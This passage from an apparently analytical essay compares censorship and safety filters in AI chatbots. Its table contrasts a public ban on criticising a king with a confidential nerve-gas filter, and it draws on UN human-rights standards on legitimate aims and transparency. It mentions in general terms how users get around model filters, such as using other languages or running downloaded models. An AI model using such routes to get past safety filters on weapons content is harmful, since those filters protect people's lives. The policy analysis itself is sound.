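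That example may overstate the risk for a chatbot's censor, because Instagram's users lost something they already valued, while a person who has never heard of a massacre doesn't miss an account of it. But friction weakens in a crisis, when people are more willing to search, as Roberts explains in Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. If 60% persisted in the example and all succeeded, only 40% would go without the information.

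People who know another language, can run a downloaded model or already suspect the truth are more likely to get an answer that a model censors. Circumvention therefore does not protect everyone's freedom equally, and mainly helps people with skill, time and a reason to doubt what they read. The same inequality gives less reassurance about a weapons filter, because the few who persist may include the people it was meant to stop.

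### A public ban and a secret filter

The measures describe how severe a control is and how far people can hold its authors to account. They don't establish whether its aim is legitimate. Two invented controls make the difference clear:

| | Published ban on criticising a king | Confidential filter on nerve gas instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One line in a system prompt | Months of work and a small charge on every answer |
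| Efficacy | Stops 80% of criticism and 0.1% of permitted questions | Stops 99% of requests for instructions and 0.5% of permitted questions |
| Adaptability | The company can remove it in minutes | The company needs weeks to retrain it |
| Transparency | Anyone can read the rule and challenge it in court | The company publishes neither the rule nor a way to appeal |
| Circumvention | Often takes only a few attempts | Takes experts many hours |

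The ban has no legitimate aim, even if it is published. The UN Human Rights Committee considers everyone in power, including heads of state, a legitimate subject of criticism, and objects to laws against insulting monarchs. The ban makes fewer mistakes and is easier to reverse, contest and get around, so someone who saw only the table's ratings, without knowing which control they described, would probably prefer it. But making the ban more accurate would make it worse, because it would then suppress more lawful criticism.

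The filter has a much better purpose, since nerve gas threatens people's lives and a detailed recipe contributes fairly directly to that threat, but this doesn't justify all of its secrecy. The UN Human Rights Committee warns states against using national security to hide information of legitimate public interest, and says that security laws generally shouldn't cover scientific progress. If a state required the filter, it would need a public law defining the forbidden material, even if the technical details stayed confidential. A company acting on its own could meet a similar standard by disclosing what subject the filter covers and letting independent experts test how much ordinary chemistry it blocks.

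Governments can also disagree about aims, or misstate them. Officials might claim that insulting the king threatens public order, and Ball and Hackemann expect authoritarian governments to stretch the definition of "harmful content" in the name of national security. Under the UN test, the state has to demonstrate the specific threat, not just assert it. The measures can provide evidence about the real aim. If a filter described as protection against terrorism lets through questions about explosives but blocks questions about the king's finances, the stated aim can't explain that pattern of mistakes.
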